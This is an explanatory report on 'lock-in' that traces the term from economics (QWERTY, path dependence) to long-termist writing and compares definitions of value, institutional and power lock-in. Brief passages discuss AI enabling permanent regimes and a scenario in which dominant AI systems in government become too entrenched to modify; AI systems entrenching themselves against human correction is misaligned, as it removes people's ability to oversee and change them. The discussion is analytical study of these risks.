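# Value lock-in, institutional lock-in and power lock-in

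## What lock-in means and where the term came from

Lock-in is an event after which all but a few of the ways a feature of society could have developed become very unlikely. The feature then stays more or less the same, possibly for a very long time. Writers have applied the word to things as different as typewriter keyboards and moral codes, so it helps to ask which feature a claim about lock-in refers to.

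Value lock-in is the lock-in of the goals and moral views that guide the actors able to shape society. It would occur if followers of one religion came to run every government, army and large company on Earth, and chose and taught their successors so carefully that nobody with power ever abandoned the faith. Presidents and laws would still change while the faith stayed the same.

Institutional lock-in occurs when the rules, offices and organisations through which a society makes and enforces decisions become fixed. An example would be a federation whose constitution has no amendment procedure, and whose courts and police stop every attempt to get round the constitution. Even if the citizens lost all faith in it and voted in a new government every four years, each new government would work under the old rules.

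Power lock-in means that the same group stays able to get its way, even if its values and institutions change. For example, if a ruling family has the only effective army on a continent, it can convert to a new religion or abolish the constitution whenever it likes, and still nobody can remove it.

### Roads and keyboards

In the 1980s economists who studied rival technologies used "lock-in" for a market that stays with one standard. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, pictured an island where everybody gets a car at about the same time, no rule sets which side of the road to use, and nobody has a preference. The more drivers keep to one side, the greater the advantage of joining them, and once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone adopts it. The timing of a traffic light or a dog running into the road might decide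 which side that is. From then on the island is "locked-in", and small rewards to individual drivers for switching would probably achieve nothing. There is no reason to think that the winning side was the better one.

The island example depends on what economists call increasing returns: an option pays more as more people take it. Many goods work the opposite way. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as it spreads, because suitable dam sites become scarce. Economic theory had mostly dealt with goods of that kind, and Arthur's paper struggled to get published. IIASA, the Austrian institute that issued it as a working paper, says publication took six years and fourteen rewrites. The *Economic Journal* published it in 1989 under a new title that included the term, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

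By then the idea had a famous example in the QWERTY keyboard, named after the first six letters of its top row. Paul David (1985) told its history in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine's typebars jammed when they struck in rapid succession, so he rearranged the keys by trial and error until the jams became less frequent. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers were building typewriters with no typebars to jam, some with an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Despite these alternatives, QWERTY had locked in by the mid-1890s.

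David's explanation centers on touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and was adapted to the QWERTY layout from the start. A typist's training was of little use on a machine with a different layout. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, learners therefore had more reason to train on QWERTY, and as more typists did so, other offices had more reason to buy the machines. Retraining a typist was also expensive, while rearranging the keys on a new machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

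### Path dependence

David called such a sequence path-dependent, meaning that its later outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. A standard illustration uses an urn that starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after three reds in a row it is 4/5. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, a single draw shifts the proportions by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The mixture therefore settles at proportions that depend heavily on the first few draws and would probably be different if the process were repeated with a new urn.

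In this simple urn both colours survive. The keyboard market resembles a version with stronger reinforcement, in which returns increase without bound. David cites a theorem by Arthur and two colleagues showing that in this version the share of one colour goes to 100 percent with probability one, though nobody can know in advance which colour.

People sometimes use "path dependence" and "lock-in" interchangeably. Petr Jedlička (2026) distinguishes them in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of some recent scenarios of AI risk. Path dependence helps explain how a trajectory became channelled, while lock-in is the process by which a choice becomes difficult to reverse. The distinction matters because history can shape an outcome without locking it in. For example, an early success for one political party may provoke a reaction that puts its opponents in office for a generation.

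QWERTY is a contested example of lock-in. In *Path dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert recounts how Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged David's claim that the later Dvorak keyboard was far superior. They showed that the claim rested on dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent at most. This seriously weakens the claim that the world is stuck with an inferior keyboard, but it does much less to undermine the account of how QWERTY became locked in. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that manufacturers could have taught typing on other layouts, but Puffert points out that they gave no evidence that any did so in the years when QWERTY became dominant. Whether a product is locked in is also a separate question from whether it is inferior, since a market can lock in to the best product available.

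### From markets to politics

Douglass North, an economic historian, applied the idea to laws and customs in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990). Lock-in there means that a solution, "once reached", is "difficult to exit from". North argued that the forces Arthur had found in technology also affect institutions. A constitution takes a lot of resources to set up. Organisations then learn to prosper under it, other contracts and rules come to rely on it, and people make plans that assume it will last. Institutions also create interest groups that have a stake in the existing arrangement and use politics to protect it, even where it rewards piracy or military rule more than useful work.

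But North thought lock-in was "much more complicated" for institutions than for machines, and Latin America shows why. In the nineteenth century, many countries there adopted constitutions inspired by that of the United States. The federal schemes stopped working after the first few years, and one country after another gradually returned to the centralised bureaucratic control that Spain and Portugal had imposed. The written rules had changed almost overnight, but the ways of enforcing rules and beliefs about what rulers may do had hardly changed. A claim that a country's institutions have locked in is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether it means written rules, enforcement or beliefs. North also thought that path dependence narrows the choices without making the outcome inevitable, because there were real alternatives at every step.

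Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, made the case to political scientists, many of whom were using "path dependence" to say little more than that history matters. Pierson preferred a narrower meaning from the political scientist Margaret Levi, that once a country has started down a track, the costs of reversal are very high. Levi compares this to climbing a tree. A climber can move to another branch, and must if the current one dies, but tends to stay on the branch where the climb began.

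Pierson expected lock-in to be stronger in politics than in markets. A bad product may lose out to a competitor, but political arrangements face little or no competition. Politicians seldom look far ahead, and the designers of political institutions generally build in a bias towards the status quo. People who hold authority can also use it to increase their advantage. Who holds power therefore helps explain why political arrangements persist, although it plays no part in the story of the typewriter.

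The concept's popularity led people to apply it more broadly. Scott Page (2006) remarked in *Path Dependence* that an idea about small early accidents had grown to cover almost any process where someone could claim to find increasing returns.

### A much longer horizon

Among writers on the long-term future, Nick Bostrom (2005) introduced a concept that later discussions rely on, though he did not use the word lock-in. In *What is a Singleton?*, he describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can fend off any threat to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart, or even a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself.

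A singleton need not lock anything in, since the voters of a world republic could keep changing its goals. But Bostrom thought a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if its surveillance and mind control were good enough, and his list of a singleton's disadvantages helps explain why. When one state among many stagnates, its rivals may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and more flourishing countries may inspire reform or revolution. A singleton faces none of these pressures because it has no neighbours.

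The philosopher Toby Ord used the term "lock-in" in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future, to describe a civilisation that can hardly change key aspects of its own future any more. The physicist Jess Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021) addressed the narrower, technical question of whether an artificial agent with stable goals could fix those goals permanently, and whether the world would then follow them. Riedel then wrote *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman; it had circulated since 2022, and other writers often give that date. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The document's main claim is that such AI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.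 It also lists earlier discussions of how likely value lock-in is, beginning with Paul Christiano in 2014 and Robin Hanson in 2018, so the idea is older than Ord's book.

It is hard to tell whether these writers took the word from economics or from ordinary English. *AGI and Lock-in* compares its definition with Ord's but not with any economist's. Either way, the meaning had changed considerably. Most railways still use a gauge that George Stephenson knew from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle two centuries ago, which is a long time in economic history. The newer sense covers periods such as a million years, about five thousand times longer. The economists were also explaining outcomes that nobody had planned. In David's account, scattered private decisions produced the QWERTY standard and have been enough to keep it. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that values might stabilise by default, but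 most of its argument concerns institutions deliberately built to last and to defend themselves. Changes in the wider economy can also end the kind of lock-in that economists described. Good enough dictation software, for example, could make QWERTY irrelevant without anyone switching to a better layout. If one set of values governs every powerful actor, no outside development could end the lock-in in this way.

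### Cooling glass

The philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) contains the best-known picture of how a society might become locked in. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Eric Schliesser in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), MacAskill compares history to molten glass. People can still shape it in many ways now, but later it "might cool, set, and become much harder to change". The result may be beautiful or misshapen, or the glass may break. MacAskill calls this pattern "early plasticity, later rigidity", and he also calls the rigidity lock-in.

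The urn behaves the same way, in that early draws affect the outcome a great deal and late ones hardly at all. The urn model includes the mechanism that causes this, but the glass metaphor does not explain what would make society harden. Schliesser calls it contentious that society is plastic now, that anyone can shape the values of the future, and that history tends from plasticity to rigidity. One of these claims could be true without the others. Society may be plastic now, for example, but everyone who reflects for long enough would shape it in roughly the same way. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for that possibility and does not claim that the far future depends much on what people do today.

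*AGI and Lock-in* gives a short argument for why a society would eventually become locked in. Suppose that each year society has some fixed chance of falling into a state it will never leave. If that chance is one in a thousand, to pick an illustrative number, the chance of still being outside such a state is about 37 percent after a thousand years and about one in 22,000 after ten thousand. No one has to want this result for it to happen. But the yearly chance may not be fixed. If it shrinks fast enough as a society learns to keep its options open, the total may never come close to certainty. The argument also assumes that inescapable states exist, and until recently there was little reason to believe that they did. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years.

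### Why AI made the idea prominent

Advanced AI changed the discussion because it might remove several causes of the fall of past regimes and creeds. Rulers and believers die, and their successors think differently. A digital mind need not age, and its owners could keep copies in enough places that no accident or assassin would destroy them all. It would also preserve far more than a text can, because people could ask it what it thought of a later invention, as they cannot ask the people who wrote the Bible. Rulers also depend on soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order or join a coup. AI systems could replace them and would not rebel, provided that someone had first learned how to give the systems the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting. *AGI and Lock-in* describes this problem as unsolved.

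These changes would affect each kind of lock-in differently. *AGI and Lock-in* reports an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. It also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They could both be right, because Sandberg's analysis is about how long rulers stay in office, not what their regimes believe. If they are, ending ageing would do much to preserve a regime's values but little to keep a particular ruler in power, and a ruler who wanted to stay would gain more from soldiers who cannot mutiny.

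## Four definitions of lock-in

Writers on the long-term future use four main definitions of lock-in. Human extinction counts as lock-in under all four, but other important cases, including a dictator who never changes policy, count under only some of them.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) says lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". He uses the idea to sort existential catastrophes, which are events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, by what they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. The *Value lock-in* entry on the EA Forum, a website for discussing effective altruism, also defines lock-in by whether change is possible, and applies it to the values that determine the long-term future, which "can no longer be altered".

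Under the persistence definition, a feature is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. Finnveden called this "predictable stability" in a 2023 interview with the newsletter Future Matters. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, had already used "lock-in" to mean that key things about society, such as who is in power, stay fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, sets a much lower threshold, requiring only that a feature become stable for centuries or longer.

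The uncertainty definition comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, which calls a persistent feature "very stable" and keeps the word lock-in for something else. It applies to features of humanity's long-term future that are at least somewhat important. Such a feature becomes locked in at a particular time if two conditions hold:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
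- After that time, the uncertainty is significantly lower, and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability.

MacAskill proposed a replacement for the concept of lock-in in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. The essay responds to the objection that the effects of present actions "wash out", eventually making no predictable difference to how good the world is. The objection does not apply to an effect that meets three conditions: it could easily not have occurred; it will, in expectation, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, assuming that life is long; and it changes how good one should expect civilisation to be, even in the very distant future.

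Five test cases show where the definitions differ.

| Case | Almost impossible to change (Ord) | Very likely to persist | Sharp fall in uncertainty | Persistent path-dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shape of the Pyramids | No | Yes, over a few thousand years | No, too unimportant | No |
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it makes no difference to expected value |
| A ruler who could change course but will not | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
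| Endless boom and bust | Yes, if nobody can end it | Only if the cycle itself is the feature | Yes | Yes, if it makes the future better or worse |
| The US or China becomes hegemon, and its government then keeps changing | No | No | Only if it rules out most long-run outcomes | Yes, if it changes expected value |

The entries for the ruler, the cycle and the hegemon assume that history could have gone differently. Several other entries depend on how one describes the case.

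### Unable or unwilling

Suppose a ruler controls the whole world and enforces one religion. The ruler could abolish it but never will. Under Ord's definition, the religion is not locked in, because the ruler could end it with an order. MacAskill objects that cases like this, in which powerful people could change society but won't, are among the central ones the concept should cover.

A defender of Ord could reply that the religion is almost impossible for anyone except the ruler to change. That is fair, but it means that any claim about lock-in must specify whose options count. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that this is often hard to do, especially for beings designed to be averse to certain changes. If the ruler retired and handed over to an AI system whose only goal was to preserve the religion, the system would have the physical means to stop enforcing it. Whether it would be "able" to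 stop depends on what the word means, and the answer would not change what happens. Finnveden told Future Matters that this was why the document did not adopt Ord's definition.

The problem becomes greater if designers can also shape the population. MacAskill thinks the citizens of a future dictatorship would probably support the regime because someone had designed them to. A regime certain that they would never rebel would not need to watch or threaten them. Millions of people there might have the means to overthrow the government, but none would want to. It would be strange to say such a society had kept its future open. Still, what it would take to reverse an arrangement depends greatly on whether people are unable or unwilling to change it.

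A ruler who has not made up their mind, however, may later give up power, or think hard about their values and change policy. The range of possible futures therefore remains open in principle, and the present policy may not last. MacAskill would still call the ruler's rise persistently path-dependent, because it makes permanent dictatorship more likely and extensive reflection less likely.

It is more precise to specify what the feature would survive. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a hypothetical institution whose values can change only through the decisions of certain people, making it "stable in the face of everything but those people's decisions". In the same sense, the ruler's religion is stable in the face of riots and invasions, but not in the face of the ruler's conversion, so whether it will last depends on how likely a conversion is. The Pyramids have withstood thousands of years of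 weather, but a government with explosives could destroy them, so their survival depends on governments continuing to want them.

People who design an institution can choose some of the disturbances it should survive. A constitution, for example, might withstand any coup but still be open to change by a vote. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Calling such an institution simply "stable" or "unstable" would leave out which changes it allows.

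### What has to stay the same

The Pyramids of Giza have stood for about 4,500 years and will probably stand for many centuries more. If a few thousand years is long enough, their shape is locked in under the persistence definition, but this is not what people who worry about the future of society mean by lock-in.

The obvious remedy is to count only important features, as *AGI and Lock-in* and Karnofsky both do. MacAskill's conditions exclude the Pyramids without a separate rule about importance, because their shape does not affect how good we should expect civilisation to be. A few thousand years would also be a tiny fraction of civilisation's life if civilisation lasts for millions of years. On that timescale, the uncertainty definition may also exclude the Pyramids. If wind and sand will eventually wear down anything people build at Giza, building the Pyramids never changed the long-run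 outcome there.

The persistence definition must also allow for some change. The Pyramids have lost most of their outer casing, and people still regard them as the same monuments. It is harder to decide how much a society can change before one of its features has ended. Suppose an economy alternates between boom and slump forever. The feature "the economy is booming" lasts only a few years at a time, but the feature "the economy swings between boom and slump" never ends. MacAskill uses such cycles as an example of lock-in that a strict persistence definition would miss.

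A Markov process illustrates the difference. In such a process, a system moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An absorbing state is one that the system never leaves. Neither boom nor slump is absorbing, because each leads to the other, but together they form a closed set, so an economy that enters it will never reach steady growth or permanent depression. A footnote to MacAskill's essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* accordingly allows a locked-in society to stay within a region of possible states instead of in one exact state.

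If the region is too large, however, almost any lasting society counts as locked in. The same footnotes describe a "common-sense utopia" that lasts for thousands of years. Its people might constantly rewrite their laws and take up new ways of life. The utopia persists if it is described only as "a world where people live well", but few would call it locked in. So the persistence definition gives the wrong answer when the description is too coarse, as here, or too fine, as with the cycle.

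The uncertainty definition also depends on how one describes the feature, but the cycle is less of a problem for it. Even if nobody can predict whether the economy will be in boom or slump in a million years, the cycle is locked in as long as other long-run patterns were once real possibilities and no longer are.

### Whose uncertainty counts

People can become less uncertain about the future without any change in where it is heading. Suppose philosophers proved that free reflection leads every civilisation to the same moral view, and divided opinion about the far future became nearly unanimous. If lock-in meant a fall in people's uncertainty, the proof would have locked in that moral view, even though history was already heading there. A regime would also become locked in merely because everyone wrongly believed that it would last forever.

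People's beliefs can be a very poor guide to the facts. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and models people and AI systems that learn from one another. The result depends on the number of agents, N, and on two measures of trust, λ₁ and λ₂, between the people and the AI systems. When (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ was 0.9, the group's estimates of an unknown quantity converged towards the truth. When it was 1.1, the group settled on a false value in all 15 simulations. If the quantity had been the lifespan of their government, an outsider could not have relied on their agreement to predict when it would fall.

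*AGI and Lock-in* addresses the problem with what it calls a pseudo-objective probability, meaning the probability that a much better informed observer would assign, perhaps one who had watched millions of civilisations similar to ours. Such an observer would have known from the start that moral views converge, so the philosophers' proof would not reduce the relevant uncertainty. A popular belief that a regime is permanent would not mislead the observer either.

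But the observer must not know everything. If the laws of physics fix all events in advance, a being that knew the position of every particle would never be uncertain about anything, and nothing could become locked in. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore has the observer treat effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather and the exact DNA of future humans, as random.

This allows someone to be unsure whether an institution is stable. If half the coins in a bag have heads on both sides and the rest are ordinary, someone who draws one without looking can say there is a 50 percent chance that it will always land heads. The coin is already one kind or the other. Similarly, someone who says "this institution is 50 percent likely to be very stable" gives even odds that the informed observer would expect it to last.

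It is unclear exactly how much the observer knows. For example, a regime's fate may depend on whether its ruler has a change of heart in old age. An observer who had seen many similar rulers could say how often this happens, but the answer would depend on which rulers count as similar, and the definition gives no rule for choosing them.

The uncertainty definition also differs from the persistence definition because it requires that the outcome was uncertain beforehand. If every civilisation is bound to reach the same moral view and keep it, that view will be extremely persistent once reached. But it never becomes locked in under the uncertainty definition, because no other long-run outcome was a serious possibility. MacAskill's first condition excludes it for much the same reason.

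### How large a fall is enough

*AGI and Lock-in* does not say how to measure uncertainty. One natural measure is entropy, from information theory. You calculate it by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding up the results and reversing the sign. The answer is in units called bits.

Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits, which matches the three yes-or-no questions needed to pick out one of them. Now suppose an event leaves only two, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy is then

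−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The event has removed about 84 percent of the uncertainty, which most people would probably call a significant reduction. If it had left four equally likely outcomes, 2 bits would remain, a reduction of a third. With six, the reduction would be only 14 percent. The words "notable" and "significantly" do not specify how large the reduction must be for an ordinary influence on history to become a lock-in event. MacAskill therefore sees no bright line between lock-in and other kinds of path dependence.

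The phrase about trivial probabilities adds a second difficulty. Suppose that one outcome rises to 0.9 and the other seven share the remaining 0.1 equally, at about 1.4 percent each. The entropy falls to 0.75 bits, a quarter of what it was. If anything below 2 percent is trivial, only one possibility remains, but if the threshold is 1 percent, all eight remain and the set of possibilities has not shrunk, even though the entropy has fallen sharply.

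Lock-in may also be gradual, with no identifiable moment when it happens. *AGI and Lock-in* describes people who first make society stable in a general way and then reflect on their values for hundreds of years. They gradually become more confident and less likely to change their minds in a major way, until their values are highly stable.

Entropy also takes no account of how much the outcomes matter. Variance does, and MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it is large when some possible futures are much better than others. Suppose seven of the eight outcomes are worth 100 and the last is worth 0. The variance at the start is about 1,094. If the event leaves one of the good outcomes with a probability of 0.9 and the worthless one with 0.1, the variance falls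 to 900. That is a drop of only 18 percent, compared with 84 percent for the entropy, because the event mostly settled which of several equally good futures might come about and hardly changed the probability of the bad one.

### Which country leads

The case of the hegemon shows how the uncertainty definition differs from persistent path-dependence. Suppose that someone creates a superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend, and that either the United States or China then comes to dominate the world. MacAskill says that in either case the government might change dramatically over time. No present law or office has to persist or be impossible to change. But which country came to dominate could still affect what the world is like in the far future.

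The amount it settles could vary enormously. Suppose there are only two long-run outcomes, A and B, and the United States and China each have an even chance of coming to dominate. The probability of A is 70 percent if the United States dominates and 30 percent if China does. Before anyone knows which country will dominate, A and B are equally likely and the entropy is 1 bit. Afterwards it is 0.88 bits, only 12 percent lower. Few people would say that the future had become locked in. But if A is worth 100 and B is worth nothing, the expected value of the future has moved from 50 to either 70 or 30. This large and lasting effect meets all three of MacAskill's conditions.

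MacAskill's concept is therefore better for deciding what to work on, because an event can matter greatly while leaving most questions open. But to apply it, one must first compare the value of different futures. Someone with no idea whether A or B is better would see no change in expected value, even if one country's victory made A certain. Under the uncertainty definition, two people with opposite moral views could agree that A had become locked in.

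Extinction has the same complication. If humans die out but most other mammals survive, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species will eventually rebuild civilisation. If none does, there is a roughly even chance that aliens will settle this part of the cosmos. If both chances are one half, the region has a one in four chance of staying empty. Extinction would lock in the absence of humans, but leave open whether anyone else lives here. If a replacement civilisation would be as good as a human one, the expected loss is a quarter of what it would be if nobody could replace humanity. For someone who expects any future civilisation to have no net value, there is no loss, so for them extinction would not meet MacAskill's third condition.

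Naming the feature also helps when applying the uncertainty definition. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of independent groups that settle space in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. This removes uncertainty about whether there will ever be a single world authority, but uncertainty about the groups' cultures could increase, because they might develop in thousands of different ways.

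### An awkward word

MacAskill considers the uncertainty definition the best available, but thinks it fits the word "lock-in" poorly. The word suggests a state that society has entered and cannot leave, while the definition requires neither that the feature has already come about nor that leaving is impossible. MacAskill adds in a footnote in *Better Futures* that the term caused a lot of confusion in drafts of the essay. The term may also lead people to underestimate what they can achieve by changing society's course, because they may overlook effects that fall short of lock-in. MacAskill now uses it only as a simplification for large amounts of path dependence. *Here Are The Pathways* accepts that "persistent path dependence" might be more precise, but keeps "lock-in" because it is short and gets the main point across.

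*AGI and Lock-in* concedes another weakness. Its definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's best guess from the settled opinion of a thoughtful society. Finnveden gave Future Matters the example of a democracy of open-minded people who have considered every argument they could think of. They would listen to a new one but are unlikely to change their minds again, so their values count as locked in. Finnveden said the definition was not suited to separating good futures from bad ones.

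Ord's definition would avoid this result, because the democracy can still change course. But the stubborn ruler can too, so excluding the democracy on that ground means also excluding the ruler, which was the main objection to Ord's definition. Separating the two cases requires something else, such as a judgement about how people arrived at their views or who had a say.

From here on, this report uses the uncertainty definition of lock-in, which covers both the ruler who will not change course and the society that never leaves its cycle. The drawback is that lock-in becomes a matter of degree, and a claim about it is incomplete without a specific feature and period. We can also know that something is locked in without knowing whether it is bad or whether anyone could undo it.

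## Value lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* applies the uncertainty definition to values. Global value lock-in happens at a particular time if two conditions hold:

- Before that time, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values.
- After that time, every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it.

Permanent lock-in would last until the civilisation ended. The document's definition also includes lock-in that ends earlier, if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects the value of the long-run future. For example, a single set of values would qualify if it governed Earth-originating life for a billion years, until aliens arrived.

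The second condition requires the powerful to already hold the values in question, which the general definition does not. Suppose two empires with opposing creeds are at war, and one is certain to win and stamp out the other's creed. The general definition is already satisfied because the long-run outcome is settled. Global value lock-in occurs only when the losing empire converts or stops being powerful.

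### Who counts, and what they hold

The definition includes no threshold for how much power makes an actor powerful. A low threshold makes lock-in harder to reach, since more people's values must fall within the set. One reasonable test is whether the long-run future would go differently if the actor had other values. Actors who are weak now also matter if they could gain power later. If rebels with a different creed have a fair chance of taking over, values have not locked in, even if today's rulers are unanimous.

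It may also be hard to say what counts as an actor. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that the future could consist of computational structures with few discernible individuals. Perhaps nobody in such a world would hold values in the ordinary sense, and one would have to ask what the whole system tends to bring about.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on designing AI systems and institutions around human values, gives a useful account of what it means for a person to hold a value. It describes an interview method for finding the criteria people use to make choices and filtering out ideological slogans. A language model asks participants about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Two participants with opposite slogans might both answer that she should talk to someone she trusts. By this standard, a government holds a value if the value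 guides its decisions, whether or not the value appears in its constitution.

The phrase "much smaller set" is vague partly because it is unclear how to count values. If a hundred creeds give way to Catholicism, Lutheranism and Calvinism, the number remaining could be three or, if they all count as Christianity, one. The number is also a poor measure of how much the remaining values differ. Two churches with similar doctrines leave a narrower range of values than a church and a militantly atheist party. In both cases, values could be locked in even though powerful people still disagree.

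### What kind of value

People can profess a value that has little effect on what they do. The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, takes the term to mean that "the values that control actions" stop changing. This fits the definition better than counting professed values does. A state could keep its official creed for a million years without value lock-in if the creed had stopped guiding its decisions. In the video *What is value lock-in?*, Jeroen Willems (2022) gives Christianity and Islam as examples and points out that the Bible and the Quran are still best-selling books. But a ruler can swear an oath on the Bible and then start a war of conquest, and book sales don't measure what governments do.

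Another distinction is between final values, which people hold for their own sake, and instrumental values, which they hold because of what they lead to. *AGI and Lock-in* recounts that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was fairly isolated. The government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853, presumably because it feared conflict with well-equipped outsiders. If its final aim was always to keep the country secure, only the means changed, so a reversal of policy need not be a change in final values. Different final values can also lead to the same policy. MacAskill observes that power helps people protect or promote whatever they value. A world in which every ruler wants a strong army may therefore contain many different final values, which would become visible only once the rulers felt safe.

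Values also differ from factual beliefs, although the two can have the same effects. Suppose everyone wants to spare animals pain, but half the population thinks that fish feel no pain. The two halves share a value but will treat fish very differently. If the belief that fish feel nothing became impossible to change, the fish would be no better off than if nobody cared about them. Still, evidence about the nervous systems of fish can count against the belief without counting against the value. Anyone who wants to preserve a value for a long time has a reason to let factual beliefs change, because an institution with outdated beliefs will pursue its goals badly.

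A society can lock in particular moral views or a method for revising them. MacAskill counts a method for how values should change as part of the values. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed encoding of values will fit badly with the new situations that advanced AI creates, so a workable approach would need continuous revision. A society that permanently commits itself to settling moral questions by open debate has locked in a method but may still change its mind about lending at interest, unlike a society that permanently bans it. But if only people who have sworn to uphold the founder's teachings may join the debate, its conclusions are largely predetermined, and the method locks in the views as well.

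### Values without influence

Willems calls the popularity of Confucianism in China a great example of value lock-in. The Communist Party suppressed Confucianism after taking power in 1949, but Willems says that it remained popular and is now enjoying a revival. Under the definition above, this is a poor example, because the values that survived belonged to people with little say in how the country was run. If the Party's power and its hostility to Confucianism had both been permanent, the Party's values would have locked in, however many people remained Confucian in private. But a creed that still has followers may regain influence, so whether lock-in has happened depends partly on the values of the powerless.

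People can also lose influence while their values continue to develop. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI systems in 2026 give too little weight to digital sentience, the possibility that software has feelings. By 2050 people recognise its importance, but the AI systems that dominate government are too entrenched to modify. An opinion poll in that world would show rapid moral change, but values would still be locked in because the people polled would no longer be powerful actors.

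### Old words, new meanings

A creed's meaning can change even if its text does not. For example, a world government might have one law that it can never amend, "protect every person". Officials might first apply it to citizens, later to all humans and eventually to digital minds, which the law's drafters never considered.

Whether the value has changed depends on what the authors meant. If they wanted to protect anyone who can suffer but did not know that software can suffer, the officials have applied an old value to new facts. If they cared only about their fellow citizens, the officials have replaced the value. MacAskill suggests that a government could settle such disputes by reloading the original version of an AI system that understood the constitution. This would be like asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of leaving its interpretation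 to the Supreme Court.

A reloaded system would first have to learn about the new situation, and its judgment might depend on who explained it. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore proposes loading several copies, informing them in different ways and letting them discuss the question. If they still disagreed, the original values may not have determined an answer.

Hanson doubts that long life brings stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age either, but in practice it "consistently rots". *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that perfect copies of an AI system's data would not prevent drift if the system stored its values as humans seem to, in a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought that new experiences can alter. An institution could reset its systems regularly, or have many of them vote so that random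 drift cancels out. Voting would not help if they all drifted the same way. The most cautious institutions might also ban any philosophy that could change their values. The paper concludes that it is more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift, but it does not claim to rule out every source. Hanson's examples show that immortality alone does not keep values stable, but they are weaker evidence about an institution that can consult an exact copy of its founders.

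Some change may be compatible with lock-in. MacAskill says that the liberal values of the US Founding Fathers have persisted for over 250 years in "modified but recognisable form". This can be called persistence only if the modified versions are counted as part of the same small set of values as the founders' own views.

### Convictions that people choose to fix

MacAskill expects that if people learn to edit their own minds precisely, some might make their convictions unshakeable. A religious zealot could choose to be completely certain of a belief, whatever the evidence. A political extremist might prove their loyalty by adopting an irrevocable preference for one party. More moderate people might face strong social pressure to make similar changes, such as making themselves permanently abhor a view that their community condemns.

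These choices fix different kinds of things. The zealot fixes a belief about what is true, and their behavior then depends partly on their values. The party loyalist fixes a preference, but would support the party's policies just as firmly if it later reversed them all. MacAskill also describes someone who wants to obey a religious teacher and wants to keep that preference, and who would therefore be able but unwilling to undo the change.

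A private conviction, however firm, is not global value lock-in. MacAskill is concerned about people who modify themselves and then hold power for an extremely long time. Suppose ten immortal people govern the world, and nine make their shared convictions unshakeable. The definition's second condition is not met as long as the tenth keeps an open mind and enough power to make a difference. It is met once all ten have fixed the same convictions, whether they did so freely or under pressure.

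### Designing the next generation

People could also lock in their values without being immortal, by choosing the values of their successors. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a believer who modifies their children's beliefs as well as their own. MacAskill expects that most new beings after AGI will be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and that parents will probably be able to choose their children's preferences too. If everyone picks values that seem decent at the time, the next generation will hold those values and probably pick similar ones for its own successors, without any ruler ordering it.

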